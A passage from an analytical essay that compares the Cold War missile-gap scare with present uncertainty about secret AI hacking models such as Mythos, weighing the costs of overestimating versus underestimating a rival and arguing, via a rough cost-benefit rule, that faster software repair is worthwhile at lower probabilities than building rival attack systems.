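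There was a similar confusion in the missile debate between what the Soviets could build and what they probably would. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the US Defense Department introduced probable figures into its estimates only in January 1960. Before that, it had given Congress figures for what the Soviets could theoretically do. Heuer's chapter adds that readers tend to interpret words such as "possible" and "probable" to fit what they already believe. When the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos calls it "quite possible" that China has excellent private models, one reader may take that to mean a 10 percent chance and another a 60 percent chance.

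### The costs of alarm and complacency

Fear of Soviet missiles had large effects even though most of the missiles didn't exist. Bird and Bird report that the first ICBM test and then Sputnik prompted the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. Greg Thielmann thinks the scare helped set patterns in the nuclear arms race that outlasted the Cold War. His passage on this appears in both the Arms Control Association article and RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021).

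The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the important thing was for the Americans to believe in Soviet power. The Americans did believe in it, and by 1961 they had far more ICBMs than the Soviet Union.

The American reaction also paid for science teaching and student aid, so not all of it was waste. Wohlstetter disputed the idea of an endless arms race, pointing out that American spending on strategic forces had fallen steeply since its high plateau of 1956 to 1961. Both views could be right, because a scare can bring forward a dozen weapons programmes even if total spending later falls.

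Alarm about AI is already pushing people to build more of it. The Decoder quotes 360's Zhou Hongyi as saying that China "cannot wait" for its models to catch up before searching for flaws on a large scale. According to Investor.bg, senior European officials told Politico that Europe urgently needed its own powerful hacking technology in response to Mythos. If each side treats the other's suspected system as real, the estimate may lead, within a year, to a secret programme that did not exist when the estimate was made.

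Underestimating a rival can also be dangerous. While outsiders underestimated the Soviet biological programme, dozens of its institutes worked on weapons that the treaty had banned. Plattner told German lawmakers that the EU, like her own agency, had not tested Mythos. Anthropic had given trusted partners early access, and she warned that Chinese companies with a similar model might not do the same. European defenders would then have no head start. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, complained that Europe had no seat at the table, and he and 29 colleagues asked the European Commission for a plan to respond to AI hacking.

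The two errors call for different responses. As a rough rule, a precaution is worthwhile if the chance that a secret system exists is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the harm it would prevent. Suppose that repairing software faster costs 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of harm from a secret system. It is then worthwhile if the chance is above 5 percent. Rushing to build a rival attack system might cost 5 units, including the risk of provoking the other side, and prevent the same harm, so it would be worthwhile only above 25 percent. At an estimate of 11 percent, or even 23, only the faster repairs are worthwhile.

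These costs are as invented as the probabilities, and a government that thought an attack system would prevent much more harm could reach a different answer. The rule also understates the case for repairs, because they protect against models that everyone knows exist, including GLM-5.3. A hospital's software update in December is still worth the money even if nobody had a secret model in June.
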